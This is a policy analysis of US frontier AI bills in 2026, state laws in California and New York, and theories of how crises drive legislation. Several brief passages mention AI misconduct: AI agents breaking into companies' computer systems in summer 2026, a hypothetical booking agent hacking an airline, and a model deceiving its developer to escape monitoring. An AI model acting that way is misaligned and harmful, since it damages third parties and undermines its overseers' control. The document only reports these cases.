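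President Trump went further the next day. In a social media post quoted by Solender, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He questioned why business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, said that China would not hold AI back, and predicted that AI and data centers would bring more economic growth than oil or the internet. His point about China is a reason to want an international agreement as well as to avoid slowing down alone. His post made it risky for House Republicans to support a strict bill seven weeks before an election, and he could veto any bill that passed.

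Congress was also short of time. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't finished its work on election security or a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The Senate used its first floor time of September on the CLARITY Act, the cryptocurrency bill, which failed on September 15, the day news of Hawley and Blumenthal's letter came out. Senate leaders would have needed several more days to take a disputed AI bill through cloture.

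A shortage of time doesn't fully explain the House's inaction, though. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Johnson could have brought up the least controversial ones under suspension of the rules. On September 16, the House had found time for a bill on data centers' energy costs, according to the Associated Press. That bill would require state regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power they need. Voters were worried about their electricity bills, and the measure didn't restrict how anyone develops AI.

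Some members of Congress were also not ready to vote on a bill. Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam were founding a caucus whose work would include starting on a federal framework for AI, although Subramanyam had already cosponsored one, the FRONTIER Act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### What the White House did meanwhile

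The administration had already begun reviewing new models without a law. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary pre-release reviews of models. The same month, his officials used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which must have made other companies more reluctant to refuse a review. By August, *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, described a government veto over which models reach the market as "already the status quo".

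On September 29, two weeks after his post about a hoax, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) introduces it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and its title indicates that the administration prefers "Super Intelligence". The administration also reached an accord with the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

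Within four months, an administration that had opposed new federal rules on AI was reviewing models before release and expecting companies to bring in auditors. These steps go further than anything Congress has passed. But a later president could end them as quickly as Trump ended Biden's order. An executive order also can't create a new right to sue a company, and a president can punish a company for ignoring an order only if an existing law allows it.

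### A substitute for a law, or a first draft

These measures could make a law less likely. Members of Congress who want to avoid a vote can say that the President is dealing with the problem, and companies that already have auditors can say that a law requiring them is unnecessary. Trump would also have less reason to sign a bill that limited his officials' discretion, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done.

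On the other hand, executive action can make a law easier to write and cheaper to comply with. Suppose an AI company already spends $10 million a year on auditors because the White House expects it to. A law requiring the same audits would cost the company almost nothing extra, and would force competitors that had avoided audits to pay for them too. Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act partly for this reason.

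Biden's executive order provides some evidence for both views. The FRONTIER Act's drafters later adopted its computing threshold, and his administration created the institute that became CAISI, so executive action gave Congress a definition and an agency to build on. But Congress passed no frontier AI law in the almost 15 months the order was in force. Republicans' hostility to anything connected with Biden probably hurt the institute's bill more than complacency did. Republicans would find it harder to object to outside audits that Trump's White House had demanded.

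An informal veto also changes what supporters of regulation should accept. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates criticized the draft too. If Hashim's reading is right, even people who badly wanted a federal law had a reason to oppose this one. The episode also showed that the company leaders' calls for a slowdown had settled little about what a bill should contain.

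So far, the orders don't seem to have stopped members from writing bills, and one later bill would turn much of the administration's practice into law. But writing a bill is easy, so this is only weak evidence that the orders have made a law more likely.

### The three bills of late 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, with Trump still in the White House. Every pending bill will then expire. The proposals made after the election are therefore mainly drafts for the next Congress, and their sponsors could write them without satisfying Johnson.

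Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. A discussion draft followed in early December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release on Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the three bills, mostly as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

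| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | New one in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Models must meet government standards | Companies need approval to release a model |
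| Power to block models | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Stricter state laws | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |

The bills differ in how the government could block a model. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need the government's permission to release an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023, so the model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to step in to stop a dangerous model, and they would have no binding federal safety standard to judge it against. The SAFE AI Act would provide such standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

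The SAFE AI Act would also apply earlier than the MONITOR Act. A company might train a model to do most of its AI research and use it internally for six months before selling it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it might not affect those six months. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally. CAISI could then require the company to keep people in charge of the research, or to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, and the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

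It would be demanding for the government too. Evaluators inside a company need to understand its technology about as well as its own researchers do, and CAISI has a small budget. The number of companies may be manageable, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, estimated that the act's highest tier covered roughly five companies. The other two bills avoid much of the staffing problem by relying on private verifiers, though the verifiers might be lenient to win clients, like the auditors in Illinois.

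All three bills put a lot of trust in the Commerce Department. A Secretary who doubted the risks could approve every model, and one with a grudge could hold up a company's products. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act combines government oversight with due process, and limits the emergency power to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if a travel-booking agent broke into an airline's computers, the developer could be liable to the airline. This would give companies a reason to be careful even if the department was lax.

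The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test models against them. But the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown in September 2026, and models could change a great deal before 2029.

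Maloy's sponsorship makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. She said it would give companies clear rules and an outside check on their work while leaving Utah free to set its own safeguards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and would have overridden some state laws. The revised version leaves stricter state laws in place and has no Republican sponsors for now. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, but Trahan says they are still talking.

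In a year and a half, the main federal proposals have gone from blocking most state AI laws for ten years to leaving stricter state laws in place. Democrats are about to control both chambers, so the bills' sponsors have less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes in committee, though they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. If any of the three bills became law as written, companies would have to follow both it and any stricter rules in states such as California and New York.

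## How California and New York passed frontier AI laws

California and New York passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still writing drafts. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed a much weaker bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against hackers, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety plan that met a duty of reasonable care.

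The developer would then have had to test the model. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could not have released it or used it internally for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, made large computing providers check their customers' identities, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

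The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

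California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Only the Senate vote reached that threshold, and the legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

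In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one used it in a risky setting.

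Newsom's point about small models can't explain why he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. His complaint about strict standards is a better explanation, since SB 53 sets hardly any.

### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published in June, did not endorse any bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage risks but disclose what they were doing, and the state would collect reports of accidents and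 protect whistleblowers.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In July he added disclosure duties for the largest companies, citing the experts' recommendations, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Once the bill regulated AI developers, it no longer had unanimous support, and the Senate's final vote in September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

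The table compares the vetoed bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models over 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own | Kept, without the duty of care |
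| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Computing providers | Must check customers | No duties | Dropped |
| Oversight board | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, mostly slower |
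| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| Model reports | Published audit reports and safety plan | Published report with each new model, including risk assessments from large developers | Added |
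| Risks from internal use | Covered by the general duties | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Added |

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices real help in making a virus. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model until safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under SB 53, the company has to summarize its tests and follow its own safety plan. If the plan allows release with a few filters, the company can release the model. It can also loosen the plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

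The penalties also differ greatly. Under SB 1047, a company that used $200 million worth of computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a harmful first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, and only large developers can be fined. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report them.

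SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer kinds of incidents. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore not have had to report some of the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 under SB 53.

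### Which companies changed their minds

Anthropic moved from qualified approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI's position changed more. By 2026 it had endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But SB 53 was also closer to OpenAI's position than SB 1047 had been. It contains no duty of care, release ban or shutdown requirement, so OpenAI could support it without accepting what it had opposed in 2024.

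The main trade groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Supporters described the bill's requirements as minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. That made the bill easier to accept, but it also meant the law would change less of what developers did.

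### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

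Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, and technology companies pressed her hard to soften it (New York Law Journal, 2025). She objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Assemblyman Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor and by then a candidate for Congress, negotiated a compromise with her.

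Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it, a common practice in New York known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has no release ban, adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold, and limits fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must register with the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the law's main features the power of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write more detailed regulations. The office could use that power to update the rules as models change, without needing a new law each time. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New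 York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### Institutions or weaker text?

California's Senate needed only a simple majority, 21 of its 40 members, to pass SB 53. The lack of a cloture rule probably mattered little, because even SB 1047, the more controversial bill, won the votes of 75% of all senators and exactly 60% of the Assembly, enough to meet a three-fifths rule in both chambers.

The size of the majority mattered more. In California, Democrats held the governor's office and large majorities in both chambers, and they also controlled New York's government. They could pass an AI bill without Republican votes, so neither sponsor had to offer the other party a concession such as preemption. In Congress, neither party has had the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster since early 2010.

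Wiener's persistence also helped. He introduced SB 53 only 100 days after the veto, with most of the arguments and supporters already in place. But such persistence is not unusual, since Blackburn and Blumenthal also reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act after it failed.

A clearer difference is that the state sponsors knew whom they had to satisfy. Newsom had explained his veto in writing and chosen the experts whose advice Wiener then followed. Hochul could promise to sign a particular text. Blackburn and Blumenthal had no such promise from Speaker Johnson when they revised their bill for him in December 2024.

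A California governor also can't stop a bill by ignoring it, the way a House Speaker can. If the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline, it becomes law.

These institutions did not prevent the veto of SB 1047, however. The governor and the bill's author were the same in 2024 and 2025, Democrats controlled the legislature in both years, and the Senate votes on the two bills were almost identical. The text changed most, which suggests that weakening it was close to necessary to get Newsom's signature. The expert report may also have helped by giving him a reason to support a bill from an author whose previous bill he had just vetoed.

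Congress did not pass the 2024 bill to authorize the federal AI Safety Institute, although the bill required even less of companies than SB 53. California and New York therefore seem to have needed both favorable institutions and modest requirements to pass their laws.

The modest laws may also make stronger ones easier to pass, because once large companies have accepted a common set of rules, a legislature can debate one addition at a time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability toward transparency after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over it. Illinois then built on the California and New York laws by adding mandatory outside audits in 2026.

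### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incident reports, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, but neither requirement starts until January 1, 2027. Companies' safety plans are public, but they don't show whether the companies follow them.

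California's Justice Department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the law, and said it could not do so without extra funding.

New York is still preparing to enforce its law, which has not taken effect. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws add some doubt about how long California and New York will be able to enforce their rules.

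### Too weak or too burdensome?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives California no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

This makes the narrow whistleblower clause a bigger problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the restriction to late amendments. SB 53's special protection may not cover an engineer who discovers a danger by chance and whose job doesn't include managing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations, but a company can take a serious risk without breaking any rule.

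SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to strict tests can be fined for skipping one, while a competitor with a vague plan has little to violate. Because the plans are published, customers and researchers can criticize the vague ones, though that may not worry every company.

Other critics argue that the requirements could burden developers and slow innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This objection was stronger against SB 1047, which could have delayed a release while a company and the state disagreed over what counted as reasonable. SB 53 mostly requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to write down and publish what they do. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

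*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also calls the law a good first step. Cuéllar helped write the report, so it partly assesses his own group's approach. It still finds that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more complete information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might automate AI research.

Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas he vetoed. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), he ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors inside companies and "kill switches". Hochul has also said New York could require a kill switch. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Moses notes that a California bill passed in 2027 would usually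 take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

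## How long attention lasts, and what crises change

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a frontier AI law a year after vetoing a stronger one. People who follow Congress often assume that a scandal leads to hearings, the public loses interest, and the bills die because members don't return to the subject. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, and they disagree about whether a bill that fails to pass while public attention is high can still become law later.

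### Four accounts of political attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people assume the government can fix things quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, including from them. Interest then declines, and in the long final stage the issue attracts attention only occasionally. Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority of people and come from arrangements that benefit many others. Social media fits that description fairly well.

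If Downs is right, sponsors have to pass a bill before people realize what they would have to give up for it. Many technology bills would then fail through agenda decay, which means they lose political attention before they can pass.

Downs based the cycle on his own reading of environmental politics and didn't measure attention. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) tested it by tracking when the federal government created and replaced organizations in different policy areas. This activity did rise and fall in cycles, usually peaking when public concern was highest or just afterwards. But the government typically kept replacing and reorganizing these bodies after the peak. A burst of attention can therefore leave behind an agency that keeps working on a problem after most people have lost interest, as Downs recognized.

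John Kingdon emphasized preparation more in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought major change happens when three things coincide: officials notice a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Attention moves quickly while proposals take years to develop, so advocates often write a solution first and wait for a suitable problem. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" (recounted in Cairney and Jones, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, 2016). On this account, a bill that misses one opportunity can pass at the next, but a crisis achieves little if no bill is ready.

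According to SuperSummary's guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon's evidence came from 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979. It mostly concerned federal health and transport policy, but researchers have since applied his ideas to hundreds of other cases. Cairney and Jones say the theory is popular partly because it is easy to use, and cite a review that found most of these applications superficial. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if a bill fails, one can always conclude that the politics weren't ready.

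*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, starts from the fact that Congress can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Specialists and interested companies manage the rest, and policy on them hardly changes for years. When attention suddenly shifts to one of these subjects, policy can change sharply. Baumgartner and Jones traced decades of news coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power. They later found a similar pattern in federal budgets, with many tiny changes and a few enormous ones.

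This theory predicts long quiet periods and sudden jumps, but not when the jumps will come. It also suggests that change comes more easily from institutions less committed to the existing policy. California enacted its privacy law three months after the Cambridge Analytica reports of March 2018, while a congressional committee took more than four years to approve a general privacy bill.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms or disclosures that draw the public and lawmakers to a problem at the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant changed less, because its effects were harder to see and people had already taken sides over nuclear power.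 Birkland would therefore expect a crisis to help legislation most when the damage is obvious and the two parties haven't yet adopted opposing positions.

### What members gain from a dramatic hearing

Members of Congress also benefit from attention without passing laws. Mayhew argued in 1974 that voters reward members for the positions they take, whether or not a law follows. Ju Yeon Park tested a version of this claim in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), using 12,821 House committee hearings held between 1997 and 2016.

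Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on subjective grounds, or tried to embarrass a witness. Asking an expert for facts didn't count. She hired 169 people who had passed a test on the definition and showed them pairs of paragraphs from a sample of 3,000. They made 30,000 choices about which paragraph sounded more like grandstanding. A statistical model turned these choices into scores, and software trained on the scores rated all roughly one million statements from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held back from training, the software's ratings correlated with the human-based scores at about 0.7, which is good but far from perfect.

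When a member's average score was ten points higher than in their other terms, their vote share at the next election tended to be 0.7 percentage points higher. Most members' scores changed by less than five points from one Congress to the next, so the usual gain would be about 0.3 percentage points or less, which would decide very few elections. The gain also seemed to depend on public interest, which Park judged by how many members spoke at a hearing. Higher scores went with a higher vote share when many members spoke, and a lower one when few did.

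Members who were better at getting bills through Congress gained no detectable advantage with voters. Political action committees, which donate to candidates on behalf of companies and other groups, did give these members more money, but didn't reward grandstanding.

These are correlations, and Park's results were mixed when she allowed for each member's own trend over time. But she checked whether members grandstand more when they are already popular, and found no link between their scores and their vote share at the previous election.

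*When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park 2021) argued that committee members grandstand when they have little power over legislation. Members of the minority party did it more, especially when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House. So speeches may be more a result of deadlock than a cause of it, since a junior member who can't schedule a markup can still confront Mark Zuckerberg on television.

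### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

By the time the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Congress had been trying to pass a general law on oil spills for 14 years. A 1970 law had made shipowners pay for cleaning up their spills, up to a limit. Later laws added separate federal funds for particular pipelines, ports and offshore wells, and coastal states wrote their own rules. In July 1975 the Ford administration sent Congress a draft bill to replace this patchwork.

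The House committee responsible for shipping turned the draft into a bill the following year. Oil companies would pay up to three cents a barrel into a $200 million fund. The fund would compensate claimants such as fishermen if their losses exceeded the shipowner's liability or if nobody could identify the ship. In exchange, states would lose the power to apply their own liability laws to the same damage or to make companies pay into similar funds.

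Walter Jones (1989), who chaired the committee, recounts what happened next in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*. Between 1977 and 1988, the committee approved a bill in all six Congresses and the House passed one in five, including votes of 322 to 59 and 288 to 11. The Senate passed its own bills in 1978 and 1986, but the chambers never agreed on a text. The main obstacle was whether federal law should preempt state law, which the Senate's 1986 bill ruled out completely.

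The sponsors also had bad luck. In 1980 they tried to attach their bill to one on toxic waste, which had become urgent after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal, New York. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions, and the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund", became the name people used for the toxic waste law. The Reagan administration then opposed an oil spill law until 1984.

There were also plenty of spills. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil, not much less than the Exxon Valdez later did. The House passed a bill nine months later, but it didn't become law. Winds had carried most of the oil out to sea, so the public saw much less damage than it later would in Alaska.

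Members of Congress had been revising the bill since the 1970s. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for an oil spill compensation fund, on condition that it later passed a law creating the fund. Jones introduced his next bill on March 16, 1989. Wallenberg (1991) reports in *Great Expectations* that one Republican colleague argued that Congress should act before a major spill occurred. Eight days after Jones introduced the bill, the Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, which gave the bill new force.

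The spill did not immediately settle the dispute over state law. On June 21, almost three months later, the committee voted 26 to 16 to keep the preemption of state liability laws. Over the next three days, three more vessels spilled oil, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the federal ocean agency. In October the White House said it would oppose removing the preemption needed for two international agreements on spills (Bush, 1989, *Statement of Administration Policy*).

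The full House nevertheless voted 279 to 143 in November to let states keep stricter laws. The spill and the administration's interest in the environment seemed to have weakened the oil industry's influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, called for a veto. The House then passed the whole bill 375 to 5.

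Even then the bill stalled. In June, Crow (1990) reported in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that House and Senate negotiators had made little progress, and that accidents off New York and Galveston might push them to finish. Their compromise let states impose stricter liability and run their own funds. The industry kept federal limits on liability in most cases. President Bush had reportedly threatened a veto to protect those limits. Both chambers approved the final text with no votes against it, and Bush signed it on August 18, 1990, almost 17 months after the spill.

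The Exxon Valdez spill was probably decisive, because the House then gave up a position it had defended since 1976. But the chambers had already moved closer in 1986, when the House offered to let states keep their compensation funds. In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern 2010), several people who worked on the act say it also helped that Bush wanted an environmental record for his reelection campaign, and that the spill happened in a year without a congressional election, which gave members time to negotiate.

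Mulkern wrote after a much larger spill, from the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, yet the Senate's leader postponed a vote on lifting the $75 million limit on damages from offshore drilling, and the Senate never held it.

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a law journal article, describes a regular pattern of environmental crises followed by legislation. Solender links the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 to a period of crisis. Lists of laws that followed disasters leave out the crises after which Congress passed nothing, so they can't show how often a crisis produces a law.

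### How long the technology bills have taken

The table applies the same measurements to the technology bills. For bills that haven't become law, the last column counts to early December 2026. The oil spill row is there for comparison.

| Subject | Triggering event | First committee approval | First floor passage | Law | Time since trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General privacy | Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | July 2022 | None | None | 8 years 9 months |
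| Children's safety (KOSA) | Haugen's testimony, October 2021 | July 2022 | July 2024 | None | 5 years 2 months |
| Cryptocurrency markets | FTX collapse, November 2022 | July 2023 | May 2024 | None | 4 years 1 month |
| Stablecoins | FTX collapse, November 2022 | July 2023 | June 2025 | July 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | July 2024 | None | None | 4 years |
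| Oil spills | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | June 1989 | August 1989 | August 1990 | 1 year 5 months |

Congress kept working on privacy and children's safety bills for years after the events that prompted them, so fading attention was not the main reason they failed. The privacy bill that came closest to passing cleared committee more than four years after the Cambridge Analytica reports, and House leaders from both parties have since tried again. Committees approved versions of KOSA in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. The bills failed because members still disagreed about preemption, private lawsuits or the duty of care.

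Agenda decay better explains what happened to AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. Senators were discussing licensing in May 2023, but by the time the much weaker AI Safety Institute bill was ready for a final deal, the mood in Congress had turned against regulation. Agenda decay also partly explains what happened after FTX collapsed. The bill to supervise exchanges expired soon after the bankruptcy. Congress did return to cryptocurrency, but by then much of the pressure came from companies that wanted a law, and public anger about lost deposits mattered less.

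The table records what Congress did, not how closely the public was watching. Determined sponsors can keep reviving a bill that most voters have never heard of. Fading attention may also hurt a bill late in the process, when a Speaker decides whether to schedule a vote. Johnson risked less by holding up KOSA in December 2024 than he would have in the week after the parents' hearing that January.

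The elapsed times also depend on the starting point. The oil spill bill took 17 months by one count, but 15 years if counted from the 1975 draft. By the longer count, even the privacy bill isn't unusually late. The oil bill also shows that a revived bill can pass after many failures, though the House first had to concede on the clause that had divided the chambers.

### Many people worry about AI, but few vote on it

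Polls on AI can mislead because they often measure support for a position but not the issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

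If 57 of every 100 voters in a district are worried about AI but only two would switch candidates over it, a member who opposes regulation risks losing only those two votes. The member might lose more by taking an unpopular position on prices or health care. This helps explain how Johnson could send the House home in September without a vote on AI. Congress may still be able to legislate on AI, since it passed a stablecoin law in 2025 even though few voters can have ranked stablecoins among their main concerns.

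AI's importance to voters was growing, however, and had risen more than any other issue's in the Blue Rose research. Both polls predate the September 2026 warnings from AI company employees and executives, so they can't show whether those warnings moved AI further up the list. A jump that month would be weak evidence of lasting concern, because Downs also expected people to be alarmed at first. A higher ranking several months later, after people had heard what regulation might cost, would be stronger evidence.

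The incidents behind the September alarm were also weaker focusing events than the Exxon Valdez. AI agents broke into companies' computer systems, which is serious but doesn't produce striking pictures like those of birds covered in oil. As with Three Mile Island, most people couldn't see any damage near their homes. Trump also called the danger a hoax, which gave Republicans a reason to treat it as a party dispute.

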